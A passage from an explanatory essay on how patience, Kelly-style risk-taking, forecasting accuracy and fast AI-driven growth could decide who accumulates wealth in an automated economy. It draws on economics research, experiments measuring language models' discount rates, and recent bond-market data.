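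Imas is probably right about most people, but the argument depends on only a few exceptions whose wealth keeps compounding. His point about falling returns is stronger, though how much it matters depends on what the owner wants to buy. Trammell gives the example of a robot that can become 100 robots within a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Suppose a robot costs as much as 100 ballet tickets this year and as much as one ticket next year. Someone who wants to see ballet gains nothing by investing in robots, since 100 robots next year will buy the same 100 tickets that one robot buys now, but someone who wants robots will have 100 times as many. The ballet lover may sensibly spend the money now, leaving the person who wants robots to accumulate the capital.

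### Hanson's long views

Robin Hanson, whose growth model appeared earlier, argues more broadly that competition will favour patience. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes history as a contest to control the distant future, though almost nobody has planned for it. Predators plan part of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and modern organisations can manage modest plans for a few years. He expects competition to keep selecting for longer views until the dominant organisations care about the distant future and can plan for it, which he calls "Long View Day".

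Hanson thinks this would be very good, because people now tolerate avoidable risks to everything that might come after them. He also sees it as a race to the top, since each country, firm or family benefits from learning to plan further ahead. He thinks the main obstacle is that long-term plans are usually bad. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone who proposes a fifty-year plan may have a long, comfortable career before it fails. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to hold planners to account.

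If patience is such an advantage, somebody should have used it by now. Hanson raises this puzzle in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* on Overcoming Bias. Returns on investment have long been well above the economy's growth rate, so a church or clan that reinvested most of its returns could have cheaply acquired a large share of future wealth. A fund that started with one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest would own half of it after 460 years, and plenty of institutions are older than that.

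Hanson offers three explanations. The first is that people may have evolved to discount the future by about half per generation, or 2 to 3 percent a year, because a child shares only half of a parent's genes. A commenter on the post argues that ageing explains more, because people who expect to be old or dead have little reason to save for themselves. The second is that humans are so bad at long-term planning, and so tempted to steal, that groups learned not to trust them with large funds. Groups invested instead in converts, children and wars, which are harder to embezzle. The third, which Hanson leans towards, is that cultures learn slowly and haven't yet found a reliable way to plan far ahead.

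His prediction is plausible if long-term planners can match everyone else's returns. Competition favors wealth that grows, whatever its owner thinks about the distant future, and the table shows how easily a short-sighted owner with a better investment can win. Hanson comes close to this point in *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, where he writes that people who care about the long run should pay more attention to their rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably survive the year but not several decades.

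### Why old fortunes haven't taken over

The historical record is discouraging. Many thousands of donors in the Islamic world set up waqfs, charitable endowments meant to last for ever, but very few of these survived or grew. The endowments of Greek and Roman temples and hospitals are all gone. By one pessimistic estimate, 99 percent of organisations disappear within a century, which is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 4.6 percent. That is more than twice the patient owner's 2-point advantage in the table.

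The failures are weaker evidence that lasting is nearly impossible than their number suggests, because many of them had the same cause. Trammell has pointed out that if conquest or a similar disaster has a 0.5 percent chance each year of wiping out every endowment in a region, each endowment has only a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. A historian who found no survivors among a million endowments might conclude that the odds of survival were one in a million. But a new endowment would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century.

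Whether AI would change the record depends on why past fortunes failed. The most familiar reason is that heirs spent the money. Ramsey had to assume that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings, but later generations often did. Trammell and Patel expect owners to invest more in ways to restrict what their heirs can do with the money. Family trusts can already leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and it might be much easier to commit an AI trustee to a policy than a human one. Longer lives would also help, since an owner who doesn't die doesn't have to leave the fortune to heirs.

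Commitment has its own problems. Strict rules may bind the fund to a goal that no longer makes sense, but under loose ones trustees can use it for purposes the founder would have hated. A capable AI might interpret the founder's wishes sensibly in new circumstances, but the founder would have to trust it to do so for centuries. The law can also undo the arrangement. The fee tail kept land in a family by preventing heirs from selling it, and most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago.

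Spending rules are easier to overcome. American law generally requires a charitable foundation to spend at least 5 percent of its assets each year, so even a perfectly patient foundation has to behave like an owner with η = 1 and a discount rate of 5 percent. A foundation that earns 5 percent never grows, but if an automated economy paid 30 percent, it could grow by 25 percent a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that the minimum would become almost meaningless unless governments raised it.

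Some funds have lost most of their value through poor investment rather than theft. Trustees managed the estate of the American lumber baron Wellington Burt for almost a century, and it shrank from about $400 million to about $100 million in today's money, even though the American economy grew enormously over that time. Patel notes that it was very hard to own a slice of the whole economy before index funds existed, and that most of the eventual gains came from a few companies. He thinks the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they had been able to hold such a slice.

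AI should make this kind of mistake rarer. Trammell and Patel expect that people with the same budget for investment advice will eventually get equally good advice. But advice doesn't help investors who can't buy the asset, and Patel worries that it has become harder to invest in the economy as a whole because so much growth now happens inside private companies.

Expropriation seems to be the danger AI is least likely to remove. Property in England was generally fairly safe, but the Crown still took the monasteries of the Catholic Church, which had owned roughly a quarter of the country. Buddhist monasteries in Japan became rich enough to be military powers, and the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed several. A fund that was slowly acquiring the world's capital would be an even more obvious target. Ramsey called wars and earthquakes the most serious factor his theory neglected, since they destroy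 the capital as well as the interest.

AI could solve the problems that come from human weakness within a family or foundation, but it wouldn't protect the fund from outsiders. Solving the internal problems may still be enough to change the outcome. At high returns, a fund needs to survive only a few decades to become very large, so it faces fewer wars and revolutions.

### How patient are language models?

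If owners let AI manage their money, how it weighs the present against the future could affect how much they save. Several experiments have measured this weighting in language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions. They then found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

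The rates ran from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with most between 4 and 8 percent. At those two extremes, $100 now is equivalent to about $121 or $177 in five years. Newer models weren't always more patient, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 11.3 percent. The choices were fairly consistent, and all but one model scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a single interest rate. When Fish and colleagues gave six of the models 36 different names for the user, the names made almost no difference.

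These are discount rates for money, but the wealth formula uses the discount rate for enjoyment, and Ramsey warned against confusing the two. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5 percent should want at least $105 next year in exchange for $100 today, however patient they are. A model that knows what savings accounts pay may therefore choose a rate of about 4 or 5 percent because it is good advice. If these rates did measure patience, a fund with a discount rate of 3.8 percent and 1 percent of the wealth would draw level with one at 11.4 percent in about 60 years.

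Other tests give quite different numbers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use with people. The answers are used to estimate a number k, such that a sum arriving after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its amount now. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were three to eight times lower. If we extend the formula to a year, $100 is worth about $17 now to those people and between $39 and $63 to the models. The rates from *EconEvals* imply $89 to $96. The models look more patient than people in this test, but such different results can't all measure one stable discount rate.

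Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. In 960 prompts, they offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum could help. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

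*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is also less favourable to the larger models. It gave models choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, varying both the amounts and the delays. A consistent chooser should wait more often when waiting pays better. Most models, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't show this pattern. Hadfield and Koh (2025) also caution in their survey, *An Economy of AI Agents*, that there isn't yet enough evidence on how AI agents behave, that researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences, and that findings about today's models may not hold for later ones.

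Developers and users may be able to choose how patient a model is. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, 2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and gave them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, changed their choices strongly in the direction they were told to. Some other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

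Changing the model's internal activity may work where instructions don't. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. Adding this pattern while the model was running made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, but adding too much made the text worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that the effect of a similar method carried over to a task that wasn't used to find the pattern, advising a user whether to take money now or later. The test covered 768 combinations of amounts and delays for each setting.

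If this works in more capable models, an owner could give a fund's AI manager any discount rate. The owner or their heirs could also change it later, so the fund would still need a way to stop them.

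## How risk-taking and forecasting accuracy decide who survives in markets

Two equally patient funds with the same investment options can still end up with very different amounts of wealth. One may invest too much or too little in a good opportunity, or misjudge how good it is. The effects of these mistakes compound, and over many investments they can outweigh a large difference in patience.

### The Kelly rule

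Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time, and anyone can bet on it repeatedly at even odds. Someone who stakes 20 percent of their wealth on heads gains 20 percent with a win and loses 20 percent with a loss, so the average gain is 4 percent. But gains and losses multiply. A win followed by a loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original wealth. Over a long run of bets, wealth therefore grows at the average of its logarithm:

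0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020,

or about 2 percent per bet. No other stake does better. The rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in the 1950s, is to stake 2p − 1 of one's wealth on an even-money bet with a chance p of winning. Beyond that point, a slightly larger stake takes away more through the losses than it adds through the wins.

| Stake on heads | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
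|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky bettors pull it up. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row ends with six times their starting wealth on average, but has a 99.4 percent chance of ending with nothing. Even at the Kelly stake, the average is a poor guide to the likely outcome. Haghani and Dewey (2017) calculate in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that $25 grows to an average of $3.2 million after 300 flips, but a median of $10,504.

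Suppose two investors bet on the same flips. The first starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth and stakes 20 percent of its own money on each flip, while the second starts with 99 percent and stakes 10 percent. The first investor's wealth grows half a percentage point faster per bet and typically catches up after about 900 bets. That takes about 900 years at one bet a year, or two and a half years at one a day.

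In a real market the odds aren't fixed, because prices depend on what everyone else buys, but the principle still holds. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe their 1992 result that an investor whose rule gives the fastest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything, and prices end up as if nobody else were trading. The rule is to save at least as much as anyone else and, in the words of *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), to "bet its beliefs", which means dividing one's investment among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. With the coin, putting 60 percent of one's wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails is equivalent to staking 20 percent on heads.

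Evolutionary finance, the study of which investment rules take over a market, has reached similar conclusions for ordinary assets. Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and colleagues assume that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their winnings. They find that an investor who divides their wealth among assets according to expected relative payoffs drives out the others, unless one of them ends up holding the same portfolio as the market.

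### Why the rule isn't right for everyone

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to the Kelly rule. His main point was that it is best only for people with η = 1, who value every doubling of their wealth equally. A person with η = 2 does best to stake about 10 percent on the coin. This gives up half a percentage point of growth per bet, but it isn't a mistake, even though the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer.

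Samuelson also argued that no number of good bets makes the Kelly rule safe. Ziemba (2016) defends the rule in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* but agrees with him on this point. He reports a simulation in which investors start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. In 1,000 runs, Kelly bettors finished with a median of $17,269, and 166 of them multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. But 13 percent finished no richer than they began, and one was left with $18. Bettors who staked half as much finished with a median of $8,043, and fewer than 5 percent of them failed to make a profit.

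Firms face a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because beyond that point its owners would rather have the cash. Eventually a run of losses exhausts the reserve and the firm fails. Firms that keep more in reserve have a chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that didn't maximize profits.

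Market selection is the process by which wealth moves towards the investors whose saving, risk-taking and beliefs make it grow fastest. An owner who wants a secure income, or simply has enough, may choose a policy that meets their goals but leads to a falling share of the world's wealth.

### The price of a wrong belief

Suppose two investors with equal wealth bet on a fair coin. One correctly believes that heads has a 50 percent chance, the other thinks 60 percent, and each divides their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to those beliefs. The price of a claim that pays $1 on heads is then 55 cents, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. The mistaken investor ends up 1.2 times as rich as the accurate one after heads, and 0.8 times as rich after tails. After one heads and one tails, they have 96 percent of the accurate investor's wealth, an average relative loss of about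 2 percent per bet.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that wealth moves between investors in this setting exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes's rule for learning from evidence, so investors with bad theories become poorer.

The general measure of the loss is relative entropy,

I = Σ p·ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability the investor assigns to it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero for perfectly accurate beliefs and positive for any others. For the mistaken investor it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

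In the 1992 result, saving was a fixed habit. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, instead let investors choose how much to save, and showed that if they are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event, provided total output stays within fixed limits. Each investor has a survival index,

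ln β − I,

where β, the discount factor, is the value of enjoyment one period from now relative to the same enjoyment today. With a discount rate of 2 percent a year, ln β is −0.02. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

The index doesn't include attitudes to risk, which seems to contradict the Kelly rule. The two are consistent because a coin bet is favourable only while somebody is willing to take the other side at bad odds. Once that person is broke, the odds become fair, and a cautious investor no longer falls behind by betting little.

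The index puts patience and accuracy on the same scale. With one bet a year on a fair coin, an investor who believes the chance of heads is 60 percent and has a discount rate of 2 percent scores −0.0404. An accurate investor with a discount rate of 4 percent scores −0.04, almost the same. The table shows the increase in discount rate, in percentage points, that would lower the score as much as various mistakes about fair coins do each year.

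| Believed chance of heads | One bet a year | 100 bets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 2 | 204 |

At 100 bets a year, the patient investor who believes the probability is 60 percent loses badly even to an accurate rival who values next year's enjoyment half as much as this year's. At that rate, even a one-percentage-point error does as much damage as the difference in patience that took 230 years to matter in the earlier example. Accuracy therefore matters more as decisions become more frequent, apart from any advantage of trading faster.

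The bets have to be independent, though. A bank that misjudges a hundred separate loans has made a hundred mistakes, but an investor who makes a hundred trades a year based on the same overoptimistic view of robots has made only one, and will discover it when it becomes clear how well robots sell.

If no investor has correct beliefs, the one with the smallest error eventually takes over, and prices come to match that investor's beliefs. This can make prices less accurate. If two equally rich investors think a fair coin has a 41 and a 60 percent chance of heads, a bet that pays $1 on heads starts near 50 cents because their errors nearly cancel. The first investor is slightly less wrong and eventually owns everything, so the price falls to 41 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of the standard models and looks for conditions under which the errors keep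 offsetting each other, for example because some investors rely partly on the market consensus.

Investors who learn can also lose to faster learners. Blume and Easley show that among equally patient Bayesian investors who all eventually learn the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate survive. Each extra unknown puts an investor behind by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the number of observations, which is on the order of 100 after 10,000 observations. An investor who starts with a good understanding of how an industry works therefore has a large advantage over one who has to infer it from prices.

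### Markets where mistaken investors survive

Real markets aren't complete. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two investors start with equal wealth and buy an asset that doubles their money every period. One knows this, while the other thinks it triples their money and saves more as a result. After ten periods, the accurate investor has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth. The asset is the only thing for sale, so the accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist. If such bets were possible, the optimist's share of the wealth would shrink toward zero instead.

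Blume and Easley admit the example is contrived, but the mechanism seems relevant to automation because it is hard to bet against a private company. People who expected far too much of AI and put all their savings into it could end up owning more of an automated economy than people who judged it correctly but spent more.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) argue in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that investors with wrong beliefs can come to dominate a market. The noise traders they describe underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher average returns. As long as these traders don't affect prices, they will almost certainly end up with a high share of total wealth, even though they spend more than rational investors do.

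Blume and Easley think part of this argument misuses the law of large numbers. Suppose a million people each repeatedly stake everything on separate even-money bets, with a 60 percent chance of winning each one. Their expected average wealth grows 20 percent per round. With infinitely many people, this growth could continue forever because somebody would always be winning. With a million, the expected number of survivors falls below one after 28 rounds, and soon everyone is broke. Blume and Easley also object that the model takes prices as given. If noise traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and others could profit from those errors.

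Blume and Easley are right about the very long run, but before round 28 the gamblers as a group look extremely successful, and most of their wealth belongs to a handful who have never lost. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that with an unlimited number of investors, markets can favour lucky investors with incorrect beliefs over skilled ones, although prices are still efficient. If the shift to automation involves only a few very large bets, many of the biggest fortunes afterwards could belong to people who took foolish risks and happened to win.

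Excessive caution is more reliably a disadvantage. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on people who dislike unknown odds and choose the portfolio with the least bad worst case. They can survive if total output is certain, but if the economy as a whole is risky, investors with correct beliefs earn the reward for bearing that risk and drive them out. An automated economy would presumably be risky as a whole, so owners who kept to safe assets because the odds were unknown would hold a shrinking share of wealth.

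### Growth, and how slowly selection works

The survival index assumes that output stays within limits, which is exactly what an AI-driven economy might not do. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies an economy that grows and finds that η matters for survival as well. In a simple version by Blume and Easley, the investor who takes over is the one with the lowest total of

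discount rate + I + η × (growth rate of the economy).

When the economy grows 2 percent a year, an owner with η = 2 has a 2-point disadvantage against one with η = 1, about the same as from making one 60 percent mistake a year. At 20 percent growth the disadvantage is 20 points. The owner with η = 1 could then make that mistake nine times a year and still overtake an equally patient owner with η = 2 who never made it. Fast growth therefore favours people who keep wanting more as they get richer over people who forecast well, at least if the growth lasts and forecasting is no more frequent than before.

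Yan finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate. If everyone has the same preferences, mistaken investors eventually disappear, but with realistic numbers in the model the process is "excessively slow". The coin example gives some idea of why. An investor who starts with half the total wealth and believes the probability is 55 percent when it is 50 still has about 38 percent of the total after a century of yearly bets. With a hundred such bets a year, the same decline takes one year. Market selection has therefore probably been weak among owners who make a few large decisions in a lifetime, but it could be strong among machines that make thousands of separate decisions a day.

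### Machines against people

The index measures how much an edge in forecasting would be worth, but not whether AI has one. Trading results are a poor way to find out. With the 60 percent coin, a Kelly bettor needs nearly 400 flips before their average growth is two standard errors above zero. Returns on the American stock market are also noisy. Haghani and Dewey put the real return over 50 years at a little over 5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent. A trading contest between AI models and people that lasts a few weeks may therefore measure mostly luck, unless it includes hundreds of independent bets. Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes is more informative, particularly with the logarithmic score, because the average gap between two forecasters' scores equals the gap in I.

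People can bet badly even when they know the odds are in their favor. Haghani and Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people, mainly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin with a 60 percent chance of landing heads. They told the players the odds and paid out winnings up to $250. A player who staked a constant 10 to 20 percent of their money on each flip had a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21 percent of the players reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen people staked everything on one flip, and two-thirds of all players bet on tails at some point. Stakes averaged a sensible 15 percent but varied wildly.

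A program a few lines long would have beaten most of these players. They already knew the odds, so this is evidence about discipline rather than forecasting. People might also be more careful with their life savings than with $25 from a researcher. Still, discipline is easy to automate, and even a machine with no better information than its human competitors could gain on them by always staking a sensible amount.

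Cheaper AI-based trading may not eliminate less rational traders. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models a market with two types of trading behaviour, one more rational than the other, whose shares change according to how well each performs. Lower costs from AI-based trading change the long-run mix. But if the types harm each other, the market has a tipping point, and the initial mix determines which type takes over. The model is theoretical, and it changes the shares using a rule that Blume and Easley have criticised economists for adopting mainly because it is traditional in game theory.

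### Hiring the same advisers

If human owners can hire the same AI as their rivals, everyone's forecasts are equally accurate, so I is the same for everyone and cancels out. Trammell and Patel assume this in their argument about high savers. In this case, owners can survive without understanding markets themselves.

Owners do need to follow their advisers' advice. An owner who overrules a good adviser on one independent bet a month, each time adding ten percentage points to a true chance of 50 percent, loses about 24 points a year. A yearly fee of 2 percent of assets costs the same as one such mistake. Equally good advice doesn't produce equal growth, because advisers with identical forecasts will recommend different stakes to owners with different values of η. If the developers of the best systems kept them for their own trading, other investors would be in the position of the person who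 believes 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent.

Widespread use of one adviser can also give everyone the same wrong forecast. Nobody then loses wealth to anybody else, but nobody bets against the error either, so the economy keeps building the wrong factories. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, worry instead that when people disagree, betting on mistaken beliefs can ruin them. They propose a way to judge when borrowing limits or trading costs might leave society better off.

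Owners without a good adviser can instead hold a slice of the whole market. In the market where heads costs 55 cents, a third investor could match the prices by putting 55 percent of their wealth on heads and 45 percent on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, they finish with exactly what they started with, while the other two win money from each other. An investor who follows this strategy keeps a constant share of the market's wealth however clever the others are, provided they save as much as the average. They need no forecasts, but they must be able to buy a slice of everything, including private companies.

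## How rapid change alters investment horizons

Even an owner who saves enough and forecasts well has to choose between projects that pay off at different times, such as a robot that earns back its cost in a year and a tunnel that takes twenty years to dig. The investment horizon is how far ahead an investor counts returns when choosing. Fast growth shortens this horizon, even for people who care as much about the distant future as the present.

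### From growth to interest rates

Ramsey's formula for the growth of consumption, g = (r − ρ)/η, also works in the other direction. Solved for the interest rate, it becomes

r = ρ + η·g,

which economists call the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, and many would rather borrow and spend some of the money now. The interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to wait. With a discount rate of 1 percent and η = 1, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, calculate that growth of 1 percent a year goes with an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent with a rate of 31 percent.

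Under full automation, high interest rates may drive fast consumption growth, rather than the reverse, because productive machines earn a high return that rewards saving. High growth and high interest rates go together in either case.

The present value of a future payment is the amount that would grow into it if invested today at interest rate r. If interest compounds continuously, a constant income that never ends delivers half its present value in the first (ln 2)/r years.

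| Interest rate | Half the value of a constant income arrives within | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $549,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | $223,000 |
| 31% | 2.2 years | $91 |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 31 cents |

The rule assumes that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues point out that this might not happen if inventors keep creating new goods worth buying, or if people care only about how much they have relative to others. Uncertainty also lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear things could go badly. In a standard version of the formula, uncertainty reduces the interest rate by ½η²V, where V is the variance of growth. With η = 2, a discount rate of 1 percent and expected growth of 5 percent, the interest rate is 11 percent if growth is certain, but 3 percent if growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage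 points.

### What a patient investor should fund

Suppose a foundation with a discount rate of zero has $100 to invest for people who will be alive in twenty years. It can use the money to plant a forest that will be worth $10,000 by then. If its best alternative earns 5 percent a year, the $100 would grow to only $265, so it should plant the forest. But if investing in robots earns 50 percent a year, the foundation can reinvest the earnings each year and end up with more than $332,000, enough to buy 33 such forests. The foundation's patience affects how much it saves, but it should choose what to fund by comparing each project's return with the interest rate.

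Some long projects still pay. The forest would be worth planting if it gained more than 50 percent a year, and any asset would be worth investing in if its income kept up with a fast-growing economy. Land might be an example, if robot factories compete for it. When η = 1, the Ramsey rule makes the interest rate exceed growth by exactly ρ. If rents grow as fast as the economy and ρ is 1 percent, half the land's present value comes from rents received after the first 69 years, whether growth is 1 percent or 30 percent. If η = 2 and growth is 30 percent, half the value comes from the first 2.2 years.

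Protecting property can also be worthwhile no matter how high interest rates are. If an owner reinvests everything, a 1 percent chance of losing it all in thirty years is equivalent to losing about 1 percent of their wealth today, because the later loss would include all the growth in between. Power grids and basic research take many years to pay off, but they may also be worthwhile if an automated economy runs so short of them that their prices rise enough.

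Hanson's long-term planners would therefore spend much of a period of rapid growth funding the same quick projects as everyone else. If growth later slowed, perhaps because the economy had reached physical limits, the interest rate would fall back towards the discount rate and forests would be a good investment again.

### Obsolescence and the value of waiting

A machine that still works perfectly can lose value because a newer one does the same job for less. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, the income from a chip falls by about 37 percent a year even if the chip never wears out. At 5 percent interest, half the present value of that income arrives within 1.4 years. For a constant income, the interest rate would have to be about 50 percent for half the value to arrive that soon. An investor in fast-changing technology therefore needs a short horizon even when interest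 rates are ordinary.

Falling prices are also a reason to delay buying. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long a scientist with a fixed budget should wait before buying a computer. They assumed that the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. A computation that takes N months on today's machine takes N·2^(−s/18) months on one bought after s months, so the scientist finishes after

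T = s + N·2^(−s/18)

months. The first month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes about N·(ln 2)/18, or 3.85 percent of N, off the second. Waiting is worthwhile if this saving is more than a month, which means that N has to exceed 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

The longer the scientist waits to start, the less time the computation will take. The best moment to start is when that time has fallen to 26 months, because after that, each extra month of waiting shortens the computation by less than a month. For a computation that would take N months if started now, the best wait is therefore 26·ln(N/26) months. If N is 60, the scientist waits about 22 months and finishes after about 48 months in total, a year sooner than by starting at once.

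| Time needed on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | 20 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months |
| 600 months | 82 months | 108 months |

If computers doubled in speed every six months, the threshold would fall from 26 months to less than nine. The scientist would then finish the 60-month computation in 25 months, 17 of them spent waiting, so faster progress would shorten the total time but increase the share spent waiting.

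The calculation is only as accurate as the forecast of progress. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the rule for scientists who run large simulations, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If no faster computer appeared, the scientist who waited 22 months would finish after 82 months instead of 60.

The rule also assumes that the scientist buys one computer and keeps it. Someone who could rent the newest machine each month at a constant price should start immediately and would finish the 60-month computation in about 31 months. The owner of the machines would then bear the cost of obsolescence and presumably charge for it.

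### Starships and rivals

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applies the same reasoning to starships. Travellers who leave early may arrive to find that people in a faster ship have already settled their destination. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap, because a civilisation may keep putting off the journey as long as it expects faster ships. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's estimate for a star 6 light years away. If growth continues at 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip will take 145 years. The trip is much longer than the scientist's 26 months because ships improve much more slowly than computers.

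When the prize goes to whoever finishes first, a rival with the same technology is no reason to hurry. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013) notes that a ship leaving at the best time arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. Waiting does more harm if a rival can earn money or win customers while the work is still going on.

Suppose a chip costs $100 today, an equally good one will cost $63 next year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Buying now instead of next year costs an extra $42, including $5 in interest. If the chip would earn $60 in its first year, the company should buy it now. If it would earn only $30, the company should wait, unless waiting would lose it customers to a rival and keeping them is worth more than the $12 shortfall. Competition can therefore justify buying machines that would otherwise be a bad investment.

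The waiting calculation also assumes that progress happens by itself. If engineers learn to build faster ships mainly by building slow ones, and everyone waits, the faster ships never arrive.

### What bond markets expect

The Ramsey rule implies that investors who expected explosive growth would want a high real return on long-term bonds. So would investors who expected AI to cause human extinction, because they would see little point in saving. Chow and colleagues therefore propose using long-term real interest rates to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year or wipes out humanity. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries, they find that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

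In the forum post that became this paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

Rates are no longer so low. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported in August that American 30-year real rates were around 3 percent, close to their highest in 18 years. The 30-year nominal rate, which also compensates for inflation, rose further in the autumn but was back near its late-August level by 25 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) put the 10-year real rate at 2.92 percent in mid-November, and Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) put it at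 2.95 percent in early December.

With a discount rate of 1 percent and η = 1, a real interest rate of 3 percent corresponds to 2 percent growth, which is ordinary. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 1 percent until it jumped to 30 percent, a 30-year rate of 3 percent would imply that they expected the jump only in the last year.

Today's interest rates are hard to reconcile with near-certainty about explosive growth in the next two decades, but they are compatible with a substantial chance of it. A bond's price reflects its average value across the futures investors consider possible, and a dollar that arrives well into a period of explosive growth is worth almost nothing to people who are already enormously rich. Suppose the 30-year real rate would be 2 percent without AI. The promise of a dollar in 30 years would cost 55 cents, compared with 41 cents at 3 percent. A 26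 percent chance that the dollar will be nearly worthless would explain the whole difference.

AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports the bank ING's estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates, mostly through expectations of growth, while inflation and government deficits matter more. If AI accounted for a fifth of the extra percentage point in the example, the implied chance of an explosion would fall to about 6 percent. Analysts Robertson interviewed put more weight on current borrowing. By mid-August, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

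Interest rates also respond to AI news in a way the simple theory doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

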